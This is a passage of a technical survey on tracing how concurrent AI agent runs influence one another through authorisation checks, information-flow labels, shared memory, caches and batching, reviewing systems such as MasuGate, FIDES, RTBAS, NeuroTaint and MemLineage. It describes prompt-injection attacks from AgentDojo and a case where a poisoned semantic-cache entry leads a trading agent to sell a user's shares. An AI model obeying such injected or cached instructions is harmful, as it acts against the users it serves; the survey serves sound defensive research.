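The record should also include reads by the authorisation system. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives an example. A team can spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. Both checks read a total of 9 and allow the transfers, which bring the total to 11.

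The agents wrote to different accounts and neither read the other's data, so a log of their own reads and writes would show no connection between them. But each transfer changes the team's total, which the policy check reads. Peng calls this failure *stale authorization*. Two operations conflict whenever *W*ᵢ, the set of things one operation's effect writes, overlaps with *P*ⱼ, the set of things the other operation's policy check reads.

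In Peng's system, MasuGate, the service that owns the data declares these sets. In the example, the service declares that the spending total belongs to a *scope* named after the team's budget, and that a transfer reads and writes that scope. MasuGate locks the scope, checks the policy, makes the transfer and only then releases the lock. The second transfer has to wait, and it fails because the total is by then 10. Two teams with separate budgets can still make transfers at the same time.

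MasuGate is designed to provide *policy-state serializability*, a form of serializability in which each effect must also be authorised against the policy data as it stood immediately before the effect. In a larger test with 256 operations competing for a budget, MasuGate committed the correct 50, as did a single global lock and a hand-written database transaction. Cedar, a policy engine, allowed an average of 80.8 when the caller supplied the spending total with each request. The excess resulted from how Peng connected Cedar to the database, since any engine would allow too many operations if it received an old total. The tests used controlled database workloads rather than deployed agents.

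The runs can affect each other even when the total is correct. One credit is left, so whichever agent transfers first causes the other's request to fail. In the shop, if the runs shared a daily refund limit, many refunds by one run in the morning would leave less for another to refund in the afternoon, even if the payment system enforced the limit correctly. The designers should either declare the budget as a channel or give each role its own budget.

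MasuGate's audit records make this influence traceable. Each record links a request to the rule that applied, the policy data the check read, the decision and the effect. To fit these records into the shop's scheme, the payment system would add the identifier of the run that made the request and the budget version the check read. A refusal also needs a record, even though it changes no data, and the refusal's influence set should include the run whose spending used up the budget.

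Waiting for human approval leaves more time for interference. Suppose A's transfer goes to a manager when the team has spent 9 credits, and B spends the last one while the manager is deciding. The transfer was within the limit when A requested it but would now exceed it. MasuGate can check the budget again after the manager approves, so that B's spending blocks A, or reserve the credit as soon as A asks, so that A's pending request blocks B. Because the mechanism determines which run influences the other, an approval record should include the budget version the manager relied on and any reservation made for the request.

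These guarantees hold only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate and the service declares its scopes correctly. An administrator who edits the database directly can invalidate a decision without leaving a trace in MasuGate's records. If the service omits a scope from its declaration, changes within that scope can do the same, because MasuGate protects only declared scopes.

The list of available tools can affect authorisation in a similar way. Khan's anomaly study describes an agent that plans to use a tool, but someone removes it while the model is still generating. To detect this, his record stores the list of tools at the start and end of each operation. If one run can add or remove tools that another uses, the tool list is a shared object and needs version numbers like any other.

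### Files and processes

Logs kept by databases and tool servers miss much of what agents do through a command line. Suppose B runs a script to check a price, and the script opens a price list that A saved in a shared folder. The tool log shows only that B ran a script. The operating system's kernel, which handles requests to open files and start programs, can record that the script read A's file, but this slows the system somewhat.

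Labels can follow data at this level through a few rules. Every process that a run starts, directly or through another process, gets the run's label. A process that reads a file takes on the file's labels, and a file takes on the labels of any process that writes to it. When one process sends data to another through a pipe or a network connection, the receiver takes on the sender's labels. In the example, the price list carries A's label. B's script picks up that label when it opens the list, and B's agent gets it with the script's output. Any file that the agent writes afterwards also carries A's label.

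These rules treat a process as a single unit, which works well for a short script but badly for a database server. After handling one request from A and one from B, the server would carry both labels and attach them to every later answer. An agent framework that runs many agents inside one process has the same problem. In such cases, the system has to stop passing labels at the process boundary and instead use the records of individual reads and writes described above.

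If B's script only checks whether the price list exists, the kernel should log that check as a read of the folder. Labels must be attached to the file itself rather than its name, so that renaming the file doesn't remove them. Shared memory is even harder to track because, once the kernel has set it up, two processes can exchange data through it without making further requests that the kernel could log.

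A monitor can instead record the agent's traffic with its model alongside system events, then match the two by process and time. If the model's reply contains a request to delete a file and one of the agent's processes deletes it a moment later, the monitor can connect the two. This helps explain why a process acted, which labels alone do not. But matching events that are close in time won't show that B's refund depended on a price list it read an hour earlier. The label from that read would still be attached when B paid the refund.

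## Carrying run labels through messages, model calls and memory

Storage records show which version of the memory summary B loaded, but not which parts of B's prompt affected the refund. The cautious rule for parent versions therefore applies to labels too. Under this *union rule*, a model's output gets every label in the model's context, including those on tool results, messages from other runs and the model's own earlier replies.

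A message carries its sender's label, and the receiver adds that label to its own context when it reads the message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to tools in FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. A tool's result and anything the tool writes get the labels of the request, its arguments and the data the tool reads. FIDES mostly uses two labels for reliability, trusted and untrusted, but it also allows labels that are sets of possible writers, which combine by union as run labels do.

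### How labels creep

Suppose sixteen runs each write a summary of their own work. In every round, each run reads one other run's latest summary and writes a new one. If the label on a run's own summary never shares a name with the label on the summary it reads, labels double in size each round, to 2 names, then 4, 8 and 16. After four rounds every summary carries every run's name, and 1,024 runs would need only ten rounds. If each run always reads the same neighbour, its label gains just one name per round, and it takes fifteen rounds for every summary to carry all sixteen names.

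The shop's memory service produces a label naming every run in just one round, because it condenses all the runs' notes into a single summary. If each new summary also builds on the last, the names of finished runs stay in the label. With 1,000 runs a day each adding a note, the label would hold 30,000 names after a month, even if only one sentence from A changed the refund.

This is *label creep*. The label still correctly includes A, but an engineer who wants to explain the $180 refund gets a list of every run in the shop. A rule that holds back refunds influenced by supplier notes would hold back every refund.

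Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent fails for this reason. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. It also includes *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in data the agent will read. Their basic agent followed the union rule, and a policy stopped it from taking consequential actions once untrusted data had entered its context. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the policy cut the average completion rate from 84% to 42%.

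### Hiding data from the model

FIDES limits label creep by keeping some data out of the prompt. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context keeps its old label. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents, with their label, just before the call.

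If B asked for the memory summary, it would get a variable name instead of the text, and could forward the summary to a manager without reading it. A's label would then be on the forwarded text but not on the decision to forward it. A policy could, for instance, require that only trusted data determine who receives a message, while allowing the message itself to contain anything.

But B needs the summary to decide on a refund, so a model has to read it. FIDES allows this in two ways. B's model can inspect the variable, which adds the text to the prompt and its label to the context. Or it can send a question to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the labels of everything the second model read. The system can restrict that answer to a fixed form, such as true or false, and FIDES records the form alongside the label. Since a true-or-false answer carries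 only one bit, a policy can let B act on it even when it comes from untrusted data.

That exception makes sense against prompt injection, since nobody can fit an instruction into one bit. It is less suitable for tracing influence. If the second model answers "true" when B asks whether this kettle tends to fail, B may refund $180 instead of $40. The shop can let B act on the answer, but the refund should still carry A's label.

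The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o and no attacks. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, union rule with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
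| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

So FIDES recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost under the union rule. Much of the remaining loss came from hiding data behind variables. Even without policy checks, FIDES's completion rate was 24 points below the basic agent's, partly because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. (The paper's introduction gives this loss as 6.3%, which does not match its GPT-4o results.) With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points, and its completion rate in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle variables even better.

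In return, Costa and colleagues found in their own review of the cases that no injection succeeded against FIDES with policy checks, whereas 152 succeeded against the unprotected basic agent. They had marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels were about as good as possible, while a real operator would have to guess where attacks might come from.

Better models won't recover every lost task. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads, such as a file of payment instructions. If the policy forbids untrusted files from causing payments, the agent should fail that task.

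Hiding data can also change what an agent does. One banking task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so the agent went by the amounts, found a large one and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success. In the shop example, B will refund $40 if it never sees the summary, so FIDES would prevent the influence rather than record it.

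Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*. Let *g* be the combined effect on the stored data of the steps that a run actually took. Explicit secrecy requires *g* to produce the same unprotected data from any two starting states that differ only in protected data. In the shop's terms, once B has chosen a sequence of tool calls, A's data cannot leak into the results of those calls without a label. The guarantee does not cover A's influence on which calls B makes, because a different sequence is a different *g*. They rejected noninterference as too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent to write anything public after reading anything secret.

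The variables also leave some information visible to the model. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES replaced each untrusted field of an email with its own variable, so the model could still count the emails. If B could count A's notes this way, a supplier with nine notes might look worse than one with none.

### Dropping the labels that did not matter

Most of a long prompt usually makes little difference to the answer. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use this to shorten labels. Their procedure has four steps:

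1. Run the model on the full context and keep its answer.
2. Take smaller contexts, each limited to documents with certain labels, and measure how likely the model would be to give the same answer from each.
3. Choose a smaller context that makes the answer almost as likely.
4. Run the model again on that context alone, and return the new answer with the shorter label.

"Almost as likely" means that

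*U*(answer | full context) − *U*(answer | smaller context) ≤ λ,

where *U* is the negative of *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising the model finds a piece of text, and λ is a tolerance that the operator sets.

One of their tests closely resembles run labelling because every document had its own label. Each question came with 14 documents, and the procedure found exactly the right subset, out of 16,384 possible ones, for 86% of 64 questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2% of questions with the smaller Llama-2 model and 13% with the larger one. That fits Khan's finding that agents are unreliable at reporting what they have read.

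The results were weaker on 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. A shorter label was possible for 647 of them, and the procedure found it for 57% of those with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In 20 hand-written agent conversations where a shorter label was possible, it found the label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. All the tests used Llama-2 models, which are several generations old. The best λ differed between datasets, so an operator would have to tune it.

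Searching through subsets takes many extra model calls when every run has its own label. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a *screener* that reads the whole history and picks out the relevant parts. One version of the screener is a second language model acting as a judge, and the other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. RTBAS takes the union of the labels on the chosen parts, blanks out everything with a label more restrictive than that union, and has the agent choose its next tool call based on what is left. If the policy forbids that call, the user decides whether to allow it.

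On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, the agent's completion rate fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. These losses probably matter more to the shop, since most of its runs are not under attack. The Slack tasks were affected most, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because many of them involve acting on untrusted web pages.

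Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the labels named the right sources, using 37 tasks they wrote about private data. The judge produced exactly the right label 70% of the time. The attention screener did so 57% of the time, the same as the union rule, which assumes that everything in the context has leaked.

### What the shorter labels leave out

The system reads every document to choose which ones to keep, so even a dropped document can affect the answer by affecting which others remain. Both groups argue that a bad choice of documents cannot make a label unsafe, because the final model call never sees the dropped text. They are right about the final call, but their argument leaves out the earlier influence on the choice.

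Suppose B's context holds three notes. Run C has written that broken lids deserve a full refund, run D has written that the shop should send a new lid, and A has written that these kettles tend to fail. With all three notes, B's model leans towards a refund. Siddiqui and colleagues' procedure looks for a smaller context that supports a refund, finds that C's note is enough, drops the other two and runs the model again. The refund carries only C's label, although B would have followed D's note and sent a lid if A had written nothing.

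In the test with 14 separately labelled documents, the choice among 16,384 contexts could convey up to 14 bits per answer, which is enough to change a refund but too little to leak a customer's file. A tracking system could account for this channel by keeping two labels, a short one for the documents behind the final answer and the full union for the choice of documents. An engineer investigating a refund would check the short label first, and the union only if none of the runs on the short label explained it.

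The methods also differ in how they treat unlabelled data. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving it the most restrictive label possible, whereas RTBAS treats it as public and trusted. The RTBAS default is wrong for tracing undeclared channels, because labels are most likely to be missing on paths that nobody listed.

### Working out the flow afterwards

If the aim is to explain effects rather than block them, the analysis can wait until the run is over. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which builds a graph of an agent's tool calls and memory operations from its log. It saves labels alongside the items in memory, so a note that one session stores still has its label when another session retrieves it days later. For each consequential tool call, NeuroTaint takes the untrusted sources that the graph connects to it and looks for evidence of influence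 in this order:

1. It adds a random marker to the source's text and checks whether the marker turns up in the tool call.
2. It measures how much of the wording the two have in common.
3. It compares their meanings, first using the whole source and then using short passages from it.
4. If it has found nothing so far, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained neutral text.

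The first three checks would probably miss the kettle refund, because "$180" shares no words and little meaning with a note about faulty kettles. The fourth could catch it, but Cai and colleagues' printed prompt has a judge predict what the agent would have done, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again. The check also removes only one source at a time. If A and C had both warned about the kettles, removing either warning would leave the refund at $180, and the judge might conclude that neither run affected it.

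To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a consequential call. NeuroTaint's *precision*, the share of reported flows that were real, was 0.921, and its *recall*, the share of real flows it reported, was 0.935. FIDES had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540.

The comparison disadvantages FIDES more than it appears to. FIDES was designed to block actions, but here it was used as a detector that treats any path from a source to a consequential call as a flow. When half of the scenarios contain a real flow, such a rule will be right about half the time. FIDES also reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, possibly more because of how it was connected to them than because of its method. Without those four, its recall would be 0.675 and its precision unchanged.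 The two systems scored nearly the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks from other researchers, though those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows.

NeuroTaint's own scores also warrant some caution. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios and decided from each one's design whether it contained a flow. They mention that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If these policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the higher threshold would have suppressed false alarms in the cases that test for them.

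Precision would also fall in a system where real flows are rare. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in 16 (8%) of the 200 scenarios without a flow. If only one in twenty of the pairs it examined had a real flow, the same error rates would make about 62% of its reports false.

NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Some of that drop probably comes from how the benchmark counts flows rather than from flows NeuroTaint missed. A stronger model ignores the planted instruction more often, and the benchmark still counts a flow in those scenarios even though none took place.

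### Summaries of summaries

Labels are harder to keep in an agent's memory because agents keep rewriting it. An agent may read an attacker's web page, write a summary and save only the summary, under its own name. A digital signature on the summary would correctly identify the agent as the writer but give no information about the page.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that records where each entry came from. Every entry includes its writer, a trust level and a list of its parents, the entries it derives from. Each parent has a weight that estimates how much it influenced the entry. The writer signs the whole record, and an append-only log makes later tampering detectable. When the memory service merges notes from A and C into one summary, the summary lists both notes as parents. Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks whether the entries behind it descend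 from an untrusted source.

To limit creep, MemLineage ignores weak links. An entry inherits the untrusted label if every link on some path back to an untrusted source has a weight above a threshold. This works less well over long chains. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before:

| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
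|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou therefore recommend a threshold of no more than 0.10 for chains of five. Lowering it further brings back more label creep, and at zero every parent counts, as under the union rule. A threshold may also miss many small contributions. If the weights are shares of influence, A could write ten notes with a weight of 0.1 each, and a threshold of 0.30 would exclude all ten even though together they made up the entire summary.

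Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage mainly in a scripted setting with no live model, where it stopped all three kinds of memory attack and signatures alone stopped one. They then tried six banking attacks from AgentDojo with a live model. When they deliberately made the agent vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. In the default setup, only one of the six succeeded without a defence, so the live test is stronger evidence that the mechanism works than that current agents need it.

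Deciding which links are weak is risky, because text can still influence a reader after its recognisable content is gone. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied this with 200 matched pairs of simulated discussions, mostly using GPT-4o mini. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both, and saw the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion.

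The summaries of the hostile discussions scored below the usual cut-off on a standard toxicity detector, yet the later agents wrote more toxic messages than their counterparts. Some of that difference may have come from the message each agent was answering. But a summary that describes a "heated" discussion could also set the tone without containing an insult. A system that searches the summary for A's words or ideas could miss this influence, whereas a list of parents would still include A's note.

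Wang and colleagues also found that removing toxic text before the summarising step greatly reduced the hidden effect, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place. This suggests that deleting A's sentence from the shop's summary may not remove A's influence. It is safer to delete A's note, rewrite the summary from its other parents, and do the same for every later entry that descends from the note. The parent lists show which entries those are.

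### Deciding what a labelled run may do

Once the refund has a label, the shop needs a rule for acting on that label. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a strict one, *separation of duty*, in which a label is a set of users and an action goes ahead only if every user in the set authorises it. For the shop, the set would contain the person or organisation responsible for each influence, called its *principal*. If a rival supplier's email led to A's note, the $180 refund would need the rival's authority as well as the shop's. The rival has no authority to grant refunds, so the payment system would refuse this one, and the rival could no longer use B's permissions by getting a sentence into the notes.

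Under this rule, label creep increases the number of principals whose lack of permission can block an action. In the example with sixteen runs, every action after the fourth round would require all the principals behind those runs to have permission for it. A principal without that permission could block another's work just by writing something that others read.

The rule also doesn't show that one principal cannot change another's authorised actions. It checks permissions only for the principals on the label, and A may affect B without leaving a label, for example by not writing a warning, by writing a note that changes which documents are chosen, or by causing a delay. Even with a complete label, if A's principal may grant refunds, the rule lets A's note raise B's refund from $40 to $180, because every principal involved has permission. B's refunds would be independent of A only if they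 followed the same distribution with and without A, and checking permissions doesn't test that.

An agent can sometimes complete its task even after an action is blocked. FIDES reports the violation in the tool's reply, so the agent can try something else. With policy checks, it completed about 50% of tasks on average with or without an attack, while the basic agent's rate fell from 42% to 39% under attack. RTBAS asks the user for approval, but only when it flags an action as involving private data. As a result, 40% to 43% of Zhong and colleagues' private-data tasks would still have been completed if the user had refused every request. MemLineage can sometimes repair the call by replacing a suspect argument, such as an account number from an untrusted email, with an authorised value from a trusted source.

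The shop could have B decide again without the memory summary and refund $40. This second attempt has to start from a context rebuilt without the summary, because in the same conversation B would still have the summary in its context and A's label would still apply. Even then, A has caused a refusal and a delay, so the payment record should link the $40 refund to the blocked refund, with A's label on the refusal.

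## Caches and batching that change another run's output

Rebuilding B's prompt without the memory summary removes A's text, but B still sends the prompt to a model server that other runs use. The server may return an answer it stored for another run, reuse another run's intermediate results, or compute B's reply in the same pass as A's. None of this appears in B's prompt, so its labels don't record it.

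### A stored answer to a different question

A semantic cache turns each new query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of earlier queries. If the similarity to one of them reaches a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. One run can therefore receive a whole answer generated for another, so this channel can carry as much influence as the memory summary.

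A match is false if the stored answer is wrong for the new query. Suppose run C asked how much to refund for a broken lid on a recalled kettle, and the cache stored the answer "$180". Run B then asks the same question about a kettle that hasn't been recalled. The two queries differ by only a word or two, so B may well get C's answer.

A looser threshold saves more calls but produces more false matches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, derive a lower bound on the errors. Let *h* be the probability that the cache returns a particular stored answer to an incoming query, and *c* the probability that this answer would be right for an incoming query. Then

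P(answer is wrong | cache returns it) ≥ 1 − *c*/*h*.

If the answer suits 2% of queries but the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third of those returns are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often an attacker can cause false matches. With GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, their stronger attack made 86.9% of ordinary questions return an answer the attacker had planted. The rate was 80.6% on AWS's caching service and 88.3% on Microsoft Azure's. Without an attack it was 0.0%, but the test counted only matches with planted entries, so it didn't measure accidental false matches. A shop could estimate its own rate of accidental false matches by comparing a sample of cached answers with fresh ones.

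False matches can also change which tools an agent uses. In another test, the cache stored tool calls together with their results. Without an attack, the agent chose the right tool in 93.2% of tasks and gave the right answer in 87.0%. Under attack, 90.6% of queries matched a planted entry, and the two scores fell to 8.7% and 3.2%. (The paper's formulas define the scores under attack as the attacker's successes, but its discussion treats them as the agent's, which is the only reading that fits the 90.6%.)

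A cached answer can also contain an instruction to act. In a case study, Zhang and colleagues connected GPTCache to a financial agent that could place trades. An attacker's session left an answer in the cache with an instruction to sell 5,000 shares of a stock. When another user asked about market news, the cache returned this answer and the agent sold shares from that user's account. The agent had produced the answer itself and the cache had stored it in the normal way, so a check on who may edit entries would not have detected the attack.

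Tracing such an effect requires each cache entry to store the identifier of the run that created it and the label on that run's context at the time. When B receives the answer, B's label should then include both. The log must also record that the reply came from the cache, because B's transcript may show it as an ordinary model reply.

The most direct fix is a separate cache for each user. Zhang and colleagues note that this stops planted answers from reaching other users, but it also lowers the cache's hit rate and stores near-identical answers many times. The shop would have to separate its caches by role or by run, because A, B and C all work for the same business. A defence with less overhead mixes a secret string into every query before comparing it, but this lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

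### Reused prefixes and rounding

A prefix cache stores numbers, called keys and values, that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it reads a prompt. If a later prompt starts with the same tokens, the server can load the stored numbers and compute only the rest. This saves agents a lot of computation, since they resend the whole conversation at every step. Response times may let one run infer another's prompt, but loading the stored numbers adds no text to the later prompt, which already contains the shared tokens.

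Reusing cached results can change the rounding in a model's calculations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small number, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. The server's order of addition can depend on how many tokens it processes in one pass, and a cache hit reduces that number. The model's scores for possible next tokens then change slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose the other one, and if that token is part of a tool call, the rest of the run can change.

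*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports how often prefix reuse changes a model's output. The researchers gave small open models 80 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents use tools over several turns. They sent one request at a time, always took the top-scoring token, and ran each configuration twice with prefix reuse and twice without, on two widely used servers, llama.cpp and vLLM. Without reuse, the two runs matched token for token in all ten configurations. Turning reuse on changed the output on between 36% and 91% of the tasks, although a reworded sentence with the same meaning counted as a change.

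The effect grew when the researchers *quantised* the model, meaning that they stored its weights with fewer bits to save memory. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, averaged over ten random task orders:

| Weight format | Tasks that prefix reuse changed |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% |

Quantisation made near-ties between the top two scores only about 1.2 times as common, but at 3 bits the cache shifted the gap between those scores 4.9 times as much as at 16 bits. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, cache reuse changed only 33.4% of tasks. The increase therefore comes mainly from the arithmetic llama.cpp uses for quantised weights, and other servers may behave differently.

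Much of this comes from rounding differences that also occur when an agent reuses its own earlier turns, rather than from another run's influence. When the researchers overwrote the cache before every task to prevent earlier tasks from having an effect, reuse still changed 40% of tasks at 16 bits and 80% at 4 bits.

The random task orders better measure the effect of other runs. Depending on the weight format, 12 to 20 of the 80 tasks matched their uncached version after some orders but not others. Only the preceding tasks had changed, so at least 15% to 25% of tasks depended on what the server had processed before them. The true share may be higher, because tasks that never matched their uncached version could also have varied between orders.

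A second cache in llama.cpp adds to this dependence. It is on by default, stores whole conversation states, and chooses among them by how much of the prompt they share. When the researchers repeated the 4-bit workload on the same server, 31 of 80 tasks changed with this cache on and 1 changed with it off. Once they restored the cache to a known state, repeated runs matched exactly. The server was therefore deterministic, but its output depended on its history as well as on B's request.

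These changes did not make the models measurably worse. On 1,300 school mathematics problems, reuse corrected 13 answers that had been wrong and spoiled 7 that had been right. The agents solved too few of their tasks for a similar comparison.

All of this assumes that the server loads the right state. vLLM looks up a stored prefix using a short key computed from its tokens, and two different prefixes can have the same key. CVE-2025-25183 is a vLLM flaw in which such a collision could make the server reuse the wrong state. B's reply could then be affected by text from another run that was never in B's prompt, as well as by rounding differences. The count of reused tokens would look normal, and to detect the error the server would have to compare the tokens behind the cache entry with those in B's prompt.

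### Neighbours in the same batch

Servers process many requests in one pass to keep the hardware busy, and the batch changes as requests arrive and finish. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how batching changes output on vLLM with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran 500 short questions one at a time and then in batches of 50, with the same weights and number format. They compared only the first token of each answer, and the top-scoring token differed for 5 of the 500 questions (1.0%). An agent may generate thousands of tokens, so a whole run has many more chances to change.

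They also prove when the top token cannot change. Let γ be the gap between the two highest scores in one setting, and let ε be the list of changes to all the scores in the other setting. The top token stays the same if

max(ε) − min(ε) < γ.

The median gap was 2.31. Going from a batch of 1 to a batch of 50 changed the most affected score by 0.28 on average, which is too little to change most tokens. For B's refund to change from $40 to $180 this way, B's model must have scored two options almost equally, either for the amount or for an earlier word in its reasoning.

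When batching changes one token, the rest of the reply can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first alone and then in ordinary batches. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before they differed, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most replies stayed different.

Gond and colleagues also explain that the computation for B's tokens never uses A's numbers. A affects only how the hardware divides and orders B's additions, which depends on the size of the batch. If A's note had different words but took up the same space in every batch, B's reply would be the same.

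Data can still affect load. If a note makes A's model write a longer reply, A stays in the batch longer and the server computes more of B's tokens in a larger batch. B therefore isn't strictly independent of what A writes, though an attacker would find this hard to use.

*Mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (experts), could be a more serious exception. If a server limits how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, A's tokens can take places that B's tokens would have had, so A's data can directly affect B's output. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the load on experts among the causes of variation in agents but gives no measurements. Gond and colleagues tested only a model without experts.

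The closest evidence comes from *CORUN*, in which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 prompts alone and then together on vLLM with CoRun, their modified scheduler. They tested three models, including the mixture-of-experts models Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, and every reply was identical in both runs. A limit on how many tokens each expert accepts would probably have changed some replies, so it seems that no such limit took effect. But the replies were at most 8 tokens long, and other servers may work differently, so an operator should check whether the server drops or redirects tokens when an expert is full.

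### What to log

The table lists what the server should record with each of B's model calls. *Kernels* here are the programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, not the core of the operating system.

| Mechanism | What crosses from A to B | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic cache | A whole answer, including any tool call | The cache entry, the run that created it, that run's label at the time and the similarity score |
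| Prefix cache | Rounding differences, or the wrong state if keys collide | The number of tokens reused, the cache entry and the run that created it |
| Batching | Rounding differences | The batch size at each step |
| All three | | Server and kernel versions, number format, hardware and cache settings |

Only the semantic cache's records should go directly into B's influence set. Adding the rounding records too would bring back label creep, because the first run to load the shop's standard instructions would appear on the label of every later run that reused them, and a batch of 50 would add 49 names to each reply. It is better to keep the rounding records separately and consult them when a replay of B produces a different refund.

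Such a replay has to reproduce the server's conditions as well as the prompt. Wu and Xu recommend rerunning the same inputs with the same batch schedule and comparing the scores. The cache must also start in the same state, which may mean restarting the server and repeating the earlier requests. If the model's output is sampled randomly, separating these effects from ordinary randomness also takes repeated runs.

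Not every server provides the necessary records. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, llama.cpp reported the number of reused tokens with every reply. vLLM 0.11.0 left that field empty on the endpoint the researchers used, although its log showed a cache hit rate of 87% to 99%. A company that rents its model from a provider may see neither the cache nor the batch. Hydari and Iqbal write that fixing the random seed usually can't remove this variation in a managed service.

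### The price of removing the effect

Turning off prefix reuse removes the rounding differences that reuse causes, but makes the server much slower. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the average request took 0.290 seconds with llama.cpp's default caches and 0.871 seconds with no prefix reuse. Turning off only the cache of whole conversations increased the default time by 5%, to 0.305 seconds, and removed nearly all the differences between repeated runs. The paper timed one request at a time, so these figures don't measure the slowdown on a busy server.

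The usual remedy for batching effects is *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. They are slower because they can't use the fastest order for each size. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang, another model server, lost 24% to 36% of its throughput in deterministic mode, which uses these kernels. The mode also slows requests that don't need it. When one of 11 concurrent requests needed repeatable output, the server's total throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

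LLM-42 applies the correction only to the requests that need it:

1. The server generates tokens in ordinary batches.
2. It recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens in a pass whose size never changes.
3. It keeps the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it uses the recomputed token and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored keys and values with those from the fixed-size pass, then continues.

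LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second with the same 11 requests. The shop could use LLM-42 for refund decisions and leave everything else on the fast path.

CoRun avoids rechecking by keeping the size constant from the start. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches that it pads to a fixed size, 256 in the main tests. Let *Y* be the reply to prompt *x* with random seed *s*, when *C* is the set of neighbouring requests, *p* the position in the batch and *a* the order of arrival. CoRun is designed to guarantee that

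*Y*(*x*, *s*; *C*, *p*, *a*) = *Y*(*x*, *s*; *C*′, *p*′, *a*′)

for any other neighbours, position and order, as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same. For the content of a single reply, this amounts to noninterference.

Zhao and colleagues report that CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gain was smallest when few requests were active and most of each batch was padding. With one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64.

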